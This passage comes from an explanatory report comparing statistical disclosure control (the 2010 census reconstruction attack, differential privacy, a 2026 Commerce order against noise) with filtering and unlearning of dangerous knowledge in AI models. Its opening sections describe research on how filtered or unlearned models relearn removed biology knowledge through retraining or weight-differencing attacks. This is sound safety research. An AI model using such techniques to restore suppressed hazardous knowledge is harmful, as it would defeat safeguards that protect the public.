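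Later experiments have found more cases of models combining scattered training examples, mostly involving the models' own behavior. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists several, including a model that began to act as if it were living in the nineteenth century after researchers trained it to give bird names from that period. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes models that absorb claims from a source more readily when other training text confirms what that source says. None of these experiments tested whether a model could rebuild a scientific fact that a filter had removed from its training data.

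The filtering studies give more direct evidence. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored no better than chance on the fill-in questions, so at 6.9 billion parameters they were not inferring much. Maiwald and colleagues found a partial effect in protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein.

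Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and scored their predictions by correlation with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins and by 0.071 when it did not. The models trained only on non-viral proteins therefore improved about 36 per cent as much, though with so few viral tests the true share could be anywhere from 13 to 60 per cent.

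So far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has grown with model size, although larger models might be expected to infer more of what was filtered out, which would weaken filters over time. Rathi and Radford found this growth up to 1.8 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues up to 3 billion, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion. But the gap grows whenever unfiltered models improve faster, even if filtered models also improve, as the filtered protein models did. The leading commercial models are also far larger than the models in these studies.

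*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues that researchers often confuse removing the influence of certain documents with removing the knowledge in them. The first succeeds if the model behaves as though it had never seen the documents, but such a model may still give the right answer by generalising from others. The two aims can differ for a scientific fact, but they are nearly the same for a private phone number, because a model can't work out the number from general knowledge.

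### What complementary suppression would cost

To block such inferences, a developer would also have to remove some harmless documents, but would have no equations like the census office's to determine which ones. O'Brien and colleagues' word list removed harmless pages because the search was crude, and there is no reason to think those were the pages a model would need to work out the missing facts.

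Shilov and colleagues came closer to removing supporting knowledge on purpose. They trained small models on English Wikipedia, using one filter that removed only articles classified as biology and a stricter one that also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They then trained the models on biology articles until they matched an unfiltered model. This took 85 million tokens after the ordinary filter and 92 million after the strict one, so removing the three extra fields increased resistance to relearning by about 8 per cent. However, the test measured only how quickly a model relearns biology from new text, and the strict filter may do more to prevent a model from inferring the missing biology. The models had only 254 million parameters, so they were probably too small to infer much after either filter.

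Filtering can be more precise for protein sequences than for prose, because biologists can calculate how similar two proteins are, and no comparable measure exists for facts written in prose. In their widest filter, Maiwald and colleagues removed every viral protein along with non-viral proteins that closely resembled one. This is very close to complementary suppression, since the non-viral proteins are harmless but were removed because a model could learn about the viral ones from them. The filtering hardly changed the models' scores on non-viral proteins.

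Filtering text does more damage to neighbouring subjects. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine out of the training text of a model with 1 billion parameters, which removed a fifth of all tokens. They measured the damage by how low a probability the model assigned to the right answers to exam questions. Biology was damaged about a third as much as medicine, and other subjects were almost unaffected.

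A census office tries to hide the extra cells that users will miss least, but a developer choosing which documents to remove may not have that option. Roland and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to develop biological weapons, and the papers that would best help a model work out a missing fact about a virus are probably the ones that vaccine researchers use most. The International AI Safety Report concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, which also suggests that developers would have to make large cuts and lose useful knowledge.

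### Unlearning as withdrawal after release

An agency that discovers a disclosure in a published table can issue a corrected edition, but it can't collect the copies people have already saved. Unlearning is the equivalent of a corrected edition for a trained model. Along with their questions, Li and colleagues published a widely used unlearning method called RMU. It trains the model further so that text on the dangerous subject produces meaningless internal signals, while the model processes other text as before.

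After circuit breaking, a model at first looks much like one that never learned the material. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering the training data did, and it costs far less than training a new model. Combining the two methods gave better protection than either alone against several kinds of attack.

But unlearning mostly leaves the knowledge in the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and asked it about the rest. The model recovered more than 88 per cent of the knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove. Since the retraining didn't include the facts in the questions, the model must have kept them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that another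 group reached a similar conclusion, that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge, much as training a model to refuse does.

In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, unlearning mostly wore off faster than filtering. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model treated with RMU relearned biology after 13 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the ordinary filter. The method introduced in *BLADE* (2026) scored very well on a standard unlearning test, but it too did worse after its developers retrained the model on the forgotten material. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning regained half of its lost ability within 30 steps, while a new method held for all 100 steps of the test, which was a hundredth as long as O'Brien and colleagues' test.

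This weakness may not show up in published scores. *PrivUn* (2026) points out that the standard tests, including WMDP, only examine a model's answers to questions. They assume that an attacker won't alter the model, which is reasonable if the model stays on a company's servers but not if its weights are public.

Glarou and Jaggi tried suppressing the knowledge throughout training instead of afterwards. They filtered out medicine and, at regular intervals, trained the model to do worse on some of the removed documents. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 20 times as much medical text as one that had only been filtered. Adding RMU to a filtered model after training increased the amount needed by only about half. But even 20 times as much text was only 2.1 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model. Maiwald and colleagues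 could likewise restore their largest filtered protein model with about $80 of computing time.

Removing knowledge from a model can draw attention to it. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, studied the most thorough kind of unlearning, in which the developer trains the model again without the unwanted text. The new model on its own reveals almost nothing about that text. But the old and new models differ only because of the removed text. Anyone who kept the old model can therefore use differencing, as with two tables, and find clues to what the text contained in the places where the models' predictions differ.

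Wu and colleagues measured how often an attacker who had the first half of a removed passage could recover the second half almost word for word. For passages from WMDP's collection of papers, an attacker using only the pre-retraining version of Phi-1.5, a small model, succeeded 8 per cent of the time. Using the retrained version as well raised the figure to 22 per cent. For the larger Llama 2, it rose only from 6 to 9 per cent. The researchers had fine-tuned the models on these passages shortly before, which makes them easier to recover than text that appeared once among billions of pages of training data.

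A company that runs its model on its own servers can reduce this risk by shutting down the old version, although someone may have saved its earlier answers. With an open-weight model, copies of the old version stay in circulation. Filtering before the first release avoids the problem unless the developer also publishes an unfiltered version. O'Brien and colleagues published both versions so that others could study the difference, but they withheld the documents their filter had removed.

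## The 2010 US census reconstruction and the noise added in 2020

The US population census, taken every ten years, is published in finer geographic detail than the business statistics. Its smallest area is the census block, often a single city block. In 2010 the country had about 11 million census blocks. About 6.2 million of them had residents, and some had only one resident.

Suppression works badly at this scale. States build their voting districts out of blocks and have to give the districts roughly equal populations, so they need a figure for every block. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), a study by Census Bureau staff and contractors, applied the suppression rules of the 1980 census to the 2010 data and found that they would have withheld up to 87.7 per cent of the block-level tables that states use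 for redistricting. The Bureau knew of this problem in 1980, and it was one of the main reasons it switched to another method in 1990.

### Swapping households

That method was swapping, which exchanges the locations of similar households. Suppose the only Asian family in a small block has two adults and two children. The Bureau might exchange its location with that of a white family of the same size a few miles away. The tables would then show an Asian family in the second block and none in the first. A reader who found a single Asian family in a table could not be sure it lived there.

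Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, explain that the Bureau chose households to swap at random but was more likely to pick those that stood out or lived in small blocks. Swapping did not change the number of residents or adults in each block. Most swaps took place within a small area, so figures for larger areas hardly changed.

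The Bureau has never revealed how many households it swapped, so *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) had to rebuild the method from Census publications, court documents and informal interviews with staff. Abowd and colleagues give some idea of the scale by reporting that 96.4 per cent of all records in the swapped 2010 file still matched an original record in the same block on sex, age band, race and ethnicity. In blocks with fewer than ten people, only 74 per cent did.

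The Bureau did not consider the swapped file safe to publish. It released individual records only for a 10 per cent sample, and only for areas of at least 100,000 people. But it published tables from the same file for every block without further protection, because it assumed that combining people's records into totals was enough to hide them.

### How many answers give a database away

The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had already proved in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003) that this assumption could fail. They showed that anyone who gets enough answers about a database can rebuild almost all of it if the answers are sufficiently accurate.

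A hypothetical block has three residents: a man of 34, a woman of 34 and a woman of 71. A neighbour knows their ages and wants to know which of them are Hispanic. The agency publishes three counts: 2 Hispanic residents, 2 Hispanic women and 1 Hispanic resident under 65. Subtracting the second count from the first shows that the man is not Hispanic. Subtracting the third from the first shows that the older woman is Hispanic, so the younger woman must be the second Hispanic resident.

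If each count could be wrong by one in either direction, six of the eight possible combinations would fit, and the neighbour could not be sure about anyone. The same error protects people much less in a large database. Suppose *n* people each have a secret yes-or-no answer. An attacker can ask how many people in any group have a yes, and no reply is wrong by more than *E*. The attacker then looks for any list of *n* answers that would give counts within *E* of every reply.

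The true count for the group of people this list wrongly marks as yes is zero, so the reply for that group was at most *E*, and the list can't contain more than 2*E* such people. By the same reasoning, it wrongly marks at most 2*E* people as no, which makes at most 4*E* mistakes in total. With 10,000 people and an error of one, the list is right about at least 9,996 of them.

This attack needs a reply for every possible group, which is far too many to collect. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that about *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen groups are enough, and that the calculation is then practical, if the errors are much smaller than √*n* (100 for 10,000 people).

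### Rebuilding the 2010 records

The Bureau published more than 150 billion figures from the 2010 census. Abowd and colleagues used about 5 billion of them, from 34 sets of tables on sex, age, race and Hispanic origin. Some tables covered blocks and others covered tracts, which are neighbourhoods of a few thousand people. The researchers left out every table about households and families.

The researchers set up equations like those for auditing a business table, but they had many more of them because the Bureau had suppressed nothing here. The unknowns were the numbers of people of each kind in a block, such as non-Hispanic white men aged 67 to 69. Commercial optimisation software found whole numbers that satisfied all the equations for an area, and the researchers turned each number into that many individual records.

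Two of the tables together gave the exact number of men and women in each of 38 age bands in every block. Up to age 21, each band covered a single year. That left only race, Hispanic origin and the exact ages of residents over 21 to work out.

One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables show that 12 were Black, 4 were white and none was Hispanic. Another table gives the sex and age of the white residents: a man aged 67 to 69, a woman aged 55 to 59 and two women aged 70 to 74. Together with the remaining tables, these allow only one set of 16 records. The white man was the only man in the block in his late sixties, so anyone who knows his name and age can learn the race and ethnicity on his record in the swapped file.

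More than one set of records can fit the same tables, so Abowd and colleagues ran a second calculation to find the largest possible difference between two sets that both fit. In 70 per cent of the inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set was possible, so it had to be identical to the swapped file. Across the whole country, two sets that fit the tables could differ in at most 20.1 per cent of their records. Both figures apply to ages in bands, and an outsider could calculate them from public data. Adding tables makes the attack stronger. With two fewer groups of tables, only 83 million people lived in blocks where a single set of records was possible.

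The researchers then compared the rebuilt records with the original answers, before swapping. When ages were grouped into bands, 91.9 per cent of the rebuilt records matched a real record in the same block, compared with 46.6 per cent when exact ages were used.

### Putting names to the records

The rebuilt records had no names, so Abowd and colleagues took names from files the Bureau had bought from four data companies between 2009 and 2011. These files contained about 287 million usable entries with addresses, sexes and birth dates. They linked a name to a rebuilt record when the block, sex and age agreed. They counted the link as confirmed if the census had recorded that person in that block with the same sex, age, race and ethnicity as the rebuilt record.

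The researchers made 166 million links between the reconstructed records and commercial files, and confirmed 68 million of them, or 41 per cent. Some of the other links failed because of errors in the commercial files, where only 37 per cent of entries matched the census on a person's block, sex and age band. To imitate an attacker with better information, the researchers also tried linking with names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself. This produced 268 million links, 78 per cent of them correct.

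The Bureau had released earlier results during a court case in 2021. Using the commercial files, it had linked 45 per cent of the population and confirmed 38 per cent of those links, or about 17 per cent of the population. Jessica Hullman's blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) reports that the confirmed share was 58 per cent with the census's own names. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

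### Would guessing have done as well?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes and filled them with people drawn at random from the national mix of ages and sexes. Then they looked in every block for randomly chosen combinations of exact age and sex, and found a match 52.6 per cent of the time.

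Giving everyone in a block its most common race and ethnicity would be right for 77.8 per cent of people. Ruggles and Van Riper multiplied this by the rate for guessing age and sex, and concluded that guessing should match all four characteristics about 40.9 per cent of the time, compared with the Bureau's reported rate of 46.48 per cent. They also pointed out that the Bureau had found more matches in large blocks than in small ones. Reconstruction should work best in small blocks, but chance matches are more common in large ones, which are likely to contain someone of almost any age.

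Ruggles and Van Riper's own figures for small blocks are less favourable to their argument. In blocks with fewer than ten people, guessing got age and sex right only 2.6 per cent of the time, while the Bureau got all four characteristics right just over 20 per cent of the time. They suggested that the Bureau's rate was so low because the tables gave ages in five-year bands, and a guess at the exact year is right about one time in five. If so, the rebuilt records were mostly correct apart from the exact age. The later comparison by age band supports this, with 74 per cent of records matching in the smallest blocks. The simulation also favoured guessing by letting any number of guesses match the same resident, whereas Abowd and colleagues let each real record match only once.

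Two papers from 2022 added other objections. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis predicted that each person had the most common race and ethnicity in their block. Francis called this a "non-attack" because the Bureau publishes block tables so that people can learn such things. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar argued that the Bureau could not rely on a single reconstruction, because a practically infinite number fit the tables and each links different people to the records. This objection does not hold for the 97 million people for whom a calculation showed only one solution, at least with ages in bands, but it still has some force for the rest of the population.

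Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing does about as well as the reconstruction overall. With the commercial names, guessing a block's most common race and ethnicity was right 45.9 per cent of the time, compared with 41.2 per cent for the reconstruction. They argue that the overall rate is the wrong test because it mixes two ways of learning about someone.

Lincoln County, West Virginia, was 96.7 per cent white in 2020. Anyone who knows that a woman lives there can guess that she is white and will probably be right. The guess would be just as good if she had never answered the census, so the Census Bureau has not broken its promise to her. On this view, an agency fails only if an attacker learns something they could not have learned without the person's record. Abowd and colleagues call this leave-one-out reasoning.

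A direct test would have meant removing one person, rerunning the swapping, the tables and the attack, and repeating this for millions of others. The researchers instead looked at about 3.4 million people for whom guessing from the neighbours should fail. These people differed from the most common race and ethnicity in their block, were the only person there of their sex and age band, and lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction.

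The table shows the percentage of people linked by each method whose race and ethnicity the method got right, when the attacker had the census's own names and ages. The proportional method guesses each race and ethnicity as often as it occurs in the block.

| | Everyone | The 3.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 77.9 | 95.2 |
| Guessing the most common | 76.6 | 2.5 |
| Guessing in proportion | 66.3 | 20.2 |

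For this group, the reconstruction clearly revealed something that guessing could not, but the attacker could link only 2.4 million of the 3.4 million people to a record, partly because swapping had moved some of them. With the commercial files, the attack was right about roughly 560,000 people, again with 95 per cent accuracy. That calculation left out anyone the commercial files had placed in the wrong block, but a real attacker could not have known which entries to leave out.

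The two sides also disagree about whether anyone would attempt such an attack. Ruggles and Van Riper note that the census asks for basic facts, many of which are available from voter or property records. In a reply to Hullman's post, Ruggles adds that an investigator would give up after noticing that most of the rebuilt data were wrong. Abowd and colleagues answer that an attacker can tell which blocks have a single solution, although a single solution proves only that the records match the swapped file. They also say that they used race and ethnicity only as an example. They say the household tables, which they did not use, might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows, but they did not test this.

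Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer published another critique of reconstruction in 2023, and Ruggles wrote in 2024 that the 2020 confidentiality programme had failed. Abowd and colleagues revised their paper to answer the critics, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* accepted it in 2025.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns leave-one-out reasoning into a mathematical limit. Take two databases, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except for one person's record. A method *M* that publishes randomly altered figures is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

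P(*M*(*x*) in *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(*M*(*x*′) in *S*).

The privacy budget, epsilon (ε), limits how much one person's record can affect the output. If ε is zero, the record has no effect, and the output is private but useless. A larger ε allows a larger effect.

Suppose the true number of Hispanic residents in a tiny block is 1 if a particular woman is Hispanic and 0 if she isn't. Before publishing the number, the agency adds a random whole number to it: 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving the probability at each step. The probability that it publishes a 1 is 1/3 if she is Hispanic and 1/6 if she isn't. No published number can be more than twice as likely in one case as in the other, so e<sup>ε</sup> is 2 and epsilon is about 0.69. A neighbour who had thought the two cases equally likely can be at most 67 per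 cent sure of either after seeing the published number.

If the agency answers the question again with fresh noise, the two ratios multiply, so one case could be four times as likely as the other and the neighbour could be 80 per cent sure. The epsilons add up to 1.39. This property is called composition, and it lets an agency set a total budget and divide it among everything it plans to publish.

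Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) point out in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* that this limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, unlike the protection from suppression, and that no later calculation on the published figures can weaken it. The agency can also publish its code and settings, as long as it keeps the random numbers secret. Publishing the details of swapping would weaken the protection that swapping gives.

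Differential privacy limits only how much one record can add to what a reader learns. Readers of the tables can still learn that most people in Lincoln County are white, and the Bureau intends them to. For the same reason, adding noise while training a language model would not hide a dangerous fact that many documents contain.

### How the 2020 system worked

The Bureau decided in 2017 that its older methods would not protect the 2020 census, as Abowd and Hawes recount in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). It built a system called TopDown, which it first used for the redistricting tables released in August 2021.

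A policy committee at the Bureau set the budget and decided how to divide it among areas and questions. Staff tested the options on 2010 data, because adjusting the settings to suit the 2020 answers would have leaked information about those answers. Their main target was that, in areas of at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within 5 percentage points of the true figure at least 95 per cent of the time.

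The system then added noise to counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. At each level it counted people in several ways, from simple totals to 2,016 categories defined by eight types of housing, two age groups, Hispanic or non-Hispanic origin, and 63 combinations of races. The noise added to each count was a random whole number from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, so some noisy counts were negative.

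Abowd and colleagues show why adding noise only to the blocks and then summing them works badly. Suppose the budget allows noise with a variance of 1 in each of the 5.9 million blocks that could have residents. The national total would then have a variance of 5.9 million, or a typical error of about 2,400 people. If the agency instead divides the same budget equally among the six levels, each total has a variance of 6, or a typical error of about 2.4 people.

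Next, the system turned the noisy counts into consistent whole numbers. It found the non-negative national figures closest to the noisy ones, giving more weight to counts with less noise, and rounded them. It did the same for the states, whose figures also had to add up to the national ones, then for the counties in each state, and so on down to blocks. At most levels it calculated the total population before the details, because fitting everything at once made the totals less accurate. The Bureau produced all the tables from the resulting file, which had one artificial record for each person.

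The Census Bureau added no noise to three kinds of figure. It kept the population of each state exact because that number determines the state's seats in the House of Representatives. It also published exact counts of the housing units in each block and of each type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and student dormitories, but added noise to the number of people living in these buildings. The privacy budget does not account for what the exact figures reveal.

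### The budget

TopDown measured its budget in rho (ρ), which belongs to a version of differential privacy suited to bell-shaped noise. Like epsilon, rho adds up across answers. The Bureau chose a total of 2.63 for the redistricting tables, with 2.56 for the figures on people and 0.07 for those on housing. The variance of the noise in a count of people was

1 / (2.56 × the level's share × the question's share).

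Counties received 10.9 per cent of the budget for people, and 76.3 per cent of the counties' share went to the total population. The typical noise in a county's total was therefore about 2.2 people. The typical noise in a block's total was about 89 people, which made that count almost useless by itself. But each of the 2,016 detailed counts for a block had typical noise of only about 3.2, and the blocks' counts had to add up to the more accurate figures for larger areas.

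To convert rho into epsilon, the Bureau allowed for a tiny probability, δ, that the limit would not hold. It set δ at one in 10 billion and used the formula

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For a rho of 2.63, epsilon is about 18.2, so one person's record could in principle make some output almost 80 million times more likely. This is a very weak worst-case guarantee. Abowd and colleagues caution that a single pair of ε and δ describes the protection incompletely, and some facts have much stronger protection than the total suggests. Someone trying to find out which block in a block group a person lives in can learn only from the block counts, which used 4 per cent of the budget for people. For that share, the same formula gives an epsilon of about 3.2, or a factor of about 24.

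A trial version in April 2021 used a total rho of 1.095, with about half assigned to blocks. After users asked for better figures, the Bureau more than doubled the total but cut the amount assigned to blocks by about four-fifths. This made the figures for larger areas more accurate and hid people's exact locations better.

Later tables used more of the budget. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (2023) describes how the Bureau tracked the cumulative privacy loss across its releases. The Bureau has also published the code, the settings and the noisy counts from before it corrected them to whole numbers, so users can estimate how much the noise may have changed a figure.

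### How far the figures were off

Abowd and colleagues measured the errors by running the final settings on the 2010 census. The table gives the average error in people per area, ignoring whether the count was too high or too low. The last column adds up the errors for all 63 combinations of races.

| | Total population | Race |
|---|---|---|
| County | 1.75 | 126 |
| Tract | 1.9 | 35 |
| Block group | 16 | 41 |
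| Block | 4.9 | 8 |

Counts for block groups were less accurate than counts for tracts because TopDown used its own groupings of blocks, designed to follow the boundaries of towns and tribal areas more closely than the official block groups do. An error of 5 people is large for an inhabited block, which has about 50 residents on average, but negligible for a county.

The errors also followed a pattern. The system could not publish negative populations, so empty blocks could only gain residents, and they gained 2.7 on average. Because block counts had to add up to the totals for larger areas, other blocks lost residents. Half of the blocks with at least 1,000 people came out at least 26 too low. The most racially diverse fifth of block groups also lost 2.9 people on average, while the least diverse fifth gained 1.7.

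A census also contains other errors, such as missed people and people counted twice. In one simulation of the 2010 census, these errors averaged 5.4 people per block and 964 per county. The noise is therefore about as large as these errors at the block level, but much smaller at the county level.

Kenny and colleagues, working outside the Bureau, estimated that TopDown and swapping produced errors of roughly similar size. Both methods produced larger errors for Hispanic and multiracial populations, and the errors could be large relative to the population of a small area. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* adds that one method can raise a figure while the other lowers it, even when their errors are equally large. A researcher comparing 2010 with 2020 might therefore mistake an effect of the change in method for a change in the population.

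Desfontaines thinks the 2020 figures were less accurate than the 2010 figures, but attributes much of the anger about them to the Bureau's openness. The Bureau had kept the errors from swapping secret, but it described the 2020 noise publicly, so users could no longer ignore the error in the figures.

### The same attack on the new figures

Abowd and colleagues also tried the reconstruction attack on 2010 data that TopDown had processed, using its settings for the later, more detailed tables. With the commercial names, the attack gave the right race and ethnicity for 42,000 of the people who stood out from their neighbours, compared with 560,000 before. Only 22 per cent of its answers for this group were right, about the same as guessing in proportion to the block's population.

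More swapping did not achieve this. When the researchers swapped 5 per cent of housing units, without singling out small blocks as the Bureau had in 2010, the attack was right 98 per cent of the time for the same group. When they swapped half, it was still right 76 per cent of the time, and most statistics were far less accurate than with TopDown.

These results are better evidence of protection than the epsilon of 18.2, but they cover only one kind of attack, and the Bureau was testing its own system. According to *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), the Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030, until the Commerce Department's order against adding noise.

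## The 2026 US order against noise in official statistics

The Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, issued Department Administrative Order 216-26 on June 4, 2026, effective immediately and without first asking for public comment. The order applies to statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls the order unprecedented as far as its authors know.

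### What the order requires

The Department of Commerce's order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), ranks the methods the two agencies may use. They must prefer coarsening, which includes rounding, grouping and ranges. They may suppress figures only as a "last resort", when a law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would make a product far less accurate or usable. They may not use noise infusion for any product.

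The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* also includes record swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). The ban therefore covers swapping, which the Bureau used for the censuses from 1990 to 2010, as well as the method it used in 2020.

The order does not change confidentiality law. One clause bars reading the order in conflict with any law, so the Bureau still may not publish anything that identifies a respondent. Before releasing a product, each agency head must also review the applicable laws with the department's lawyers. If neither coarsening nor suppression can protect a table well enough, the agency may not lawfully publish it.

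The Bureau lists several exemptions. The order does not affect statistics the Bureau has already published, such as the 2020 census. Staff can keep using internal files that already contain noise, provided they add no more. Outside researchers in secure research centres can use other methods, as can staff writing papers or giving talks, if they state that the views are their own. Some employment statistics rely on state records, and where a state's agreement with the Bureau requires noise, the Bureau will keep adding it until the two sides change the agreement. Brookings' *What's the noise?* adds that a synthetic version of a survey on income and benefits is also exempt.

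### How coarse totals can expose a firm

Dwork and six co-authors, including John Abowd, use an invented county to argue that coarsening can fail even when an agency applies it in good faith. The county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency can't publish a figure for a single firm, so it groups the firms by town, by industry and by type of ownership. North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler are publicly owned.

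Dwork and colleagues give no employment figures, but the numbers from the earlier brewing table fit their example. North Bend's brewery has 12 employees and its bottler 30, while South Bend's brewery has 25 and its bottler 5. The agency publishes only these totals:

| | Group | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| A | North Bend | 42 |
| B | South Bend | 30 |
| C | Brewing | 37 |
| D | Bottling | 35 |
| E | Publicly owned firms | 17 |

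The first four totals give the same equations as the earlier table. If North Bend's brewery has *x* employees, South Bend's bottler has *x* − 7, and *x* can be anything from 7 to 37. D gives no new information, because it equals A plus B minus C.

But E is the sum of North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler, so

*x* + (*x* − 7) = 17,

which makes *x* equal to 12. The other three firms must then have 30, 25 and 5 employees. Anyone can do this calculation without knowing anything about the firms beforehand.

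In this example, coarsening amounts to hiding the four inner cells of a table and publishing its totals. An agency that coarsens its tables therefore needs the same kind of audit as one that suppresses cells, and the audit has to cover every other total the agency publishes about the same firms.

The example is easy to attack because each total covers only two firms. The Bureau's old rule requiring at least three establishments in a cell would have blocked all five totals. But a larger county could pass that rule and still have the same problem. If it has three towns and three industries, with one firm per industry in each town, every town or industry total covers three firms. The totals give five independent equations for nine unknowns, so four more totals, by ownership or size for instance, could be enough to work out every firm's figure.

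The order also allows rounding, so Dwork and colleagues go too far when they conclude that without noise, elementary calculations destroy confidentiality. If the agency rounded each total to the nearest ten, with fives rounded up, it would publish 40, 30, 40, 40 and 20. A reader could then work out only that North Bend's brewery has between 8 and 16 employees.

Rounding is still harder to rely on than noise. Each additional rounded total can narrow the range of possible true counts, and Dinur and Nissim's proof that enough accurate answers reveal a database applies to rounding errors too. Rounding also sets no limit, as epsilon does, on how much the published figures can reveal about one person. A count of 14 becomes 10 and a count of 15 becomes 20, so someone who knows about 14 of the people can tell for certain whether there is a fifteenth.

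Rounding can also distort figures more than noise does. If 1,000 census blocks had four residents each, rounding to the nearest ten would make every block look empty and give a total of zero instead of 4,000. Random noise added to each block would mostly cancel out in the total. The agency could round the total for the whole area separately, but then the block figures would no longer add up to it.

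### Effects so far

BEA had been about to adopt noise, but it switched to grouping and rounding for its figures on new foreign investment, released six days after the order. BEA says the change lets it publish more data while protecting the firms in its surveys, but it does not compare the result with what noise would have allowed.

The most visible effect has been on the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey of subjects such as income, commuting and health insurance. It is the only source of local figures for most of these subjects. On August 4 the Bureau indefinitely delayed the survey's one-year estimates for 2025 while it assessed the order. Insights Association's *IA Raises Concerns About Indefinite Delay of ACS Data* reports that the association and 106 other groups signed a letter of protest to the Commerce Secretary in September. The letter (The Census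 Project, 2026) urged the department to work with the Bureau to resolve the problem.

The Bureau released the estimates on October 29, about seven weeks later in the year than the previous set, which came out on September 11. An area needs at least 65,000 people to appear in the main tables and 20,000 to appear in a simpler supplementary set (Census Bureau, 2026). The thresholds were the same for the previous release (Delaware Office of State Planning Coordination, 2025), so the Bureau did not drop smaller places by raising them, though it could have reduced the detail within individual tables. In September, Jarosz (2026) had told other users of the survey in *ACS Data Delay* that some loss of detail seemed unavoidable.

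The October release is a weak test of the order because the Bureau plans to change the survey's methods gradually, finishing by 2029. Areas with at least 20,000 people are also much easier to protect than the neighbourhoods covered by the survey's five-year estimates, which go down to block groups. The Association of Public Data Users, which represents people who work with government statistics, predicted in August in *Explaining Department Administrative Order* that the order would start to affect the five-year estimates this year.

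Most of the Bureau's economic indicators already use suppression and will stay as they are, and the Quarterly Financial Report will go back to it. The Bureau is looking for a method to replace noise in County Business Patterns, where suppression used to leave more than half of the most detailed county figures blank.

The order is hardest to apply to the census itself. The Bureau intends to release trial data in mid-2027 and use the public's comments to plan for 2030. Abowd told NPR, in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), that the Bureau would have to completely redesign its redistricting data, and that most mapmakers would probably find the coarsened version unusable. Although Abowd designed the system that the order bans, the Bureau's test of its 1980 suppression rules supports his view, because those rules would have withheld most block-level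 redistricting tables. The Bureau could instead publish each block's population and give race only for larger areas, but states also use the race figures when they draw districts.

The order was still in force at the end of October 2026, when CTData (2026), a Connecticut data organisation, described the new estimates as the survey's first release under the policy. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but the Bureau has to settle much of the design before then.

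### Are figures without noise more accurate?

The department says the order is meant to give the public accurate and objective information. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but did not answer when NPR asked for examples.

A reader commenting on Dwork and colleagues' post cited the 2020 census tables, which show 17 Native Americans in Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village in New York. The reader doubted that they existed but could not tell whether the number came from noise, a mistake on a form or real residents. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who hosts the blog, strongly opposes the order but agreed that absurd-looking results are a disadvantage of differential privacy.

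Coarsening avoids this problem. According to the Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), a coarsened figure is true but less detailed, and a suppressed one is absent. A local official can explain a range of 10–19 to a town council more easily than a precise number that may be wrong.

Slow Boring's *Privacy concerns are breaking the Census*, written before the order, argues that private companies already know so much about people that making census data less accurate adds very little privacy. This resembles Ruggles and Van Riper's objection to the reconstruction experiment. The argument supports accepting more risk, which the Bureau could do by adding less noise. The department has instead banned noise and kept the legal duty of confidentiality in full.

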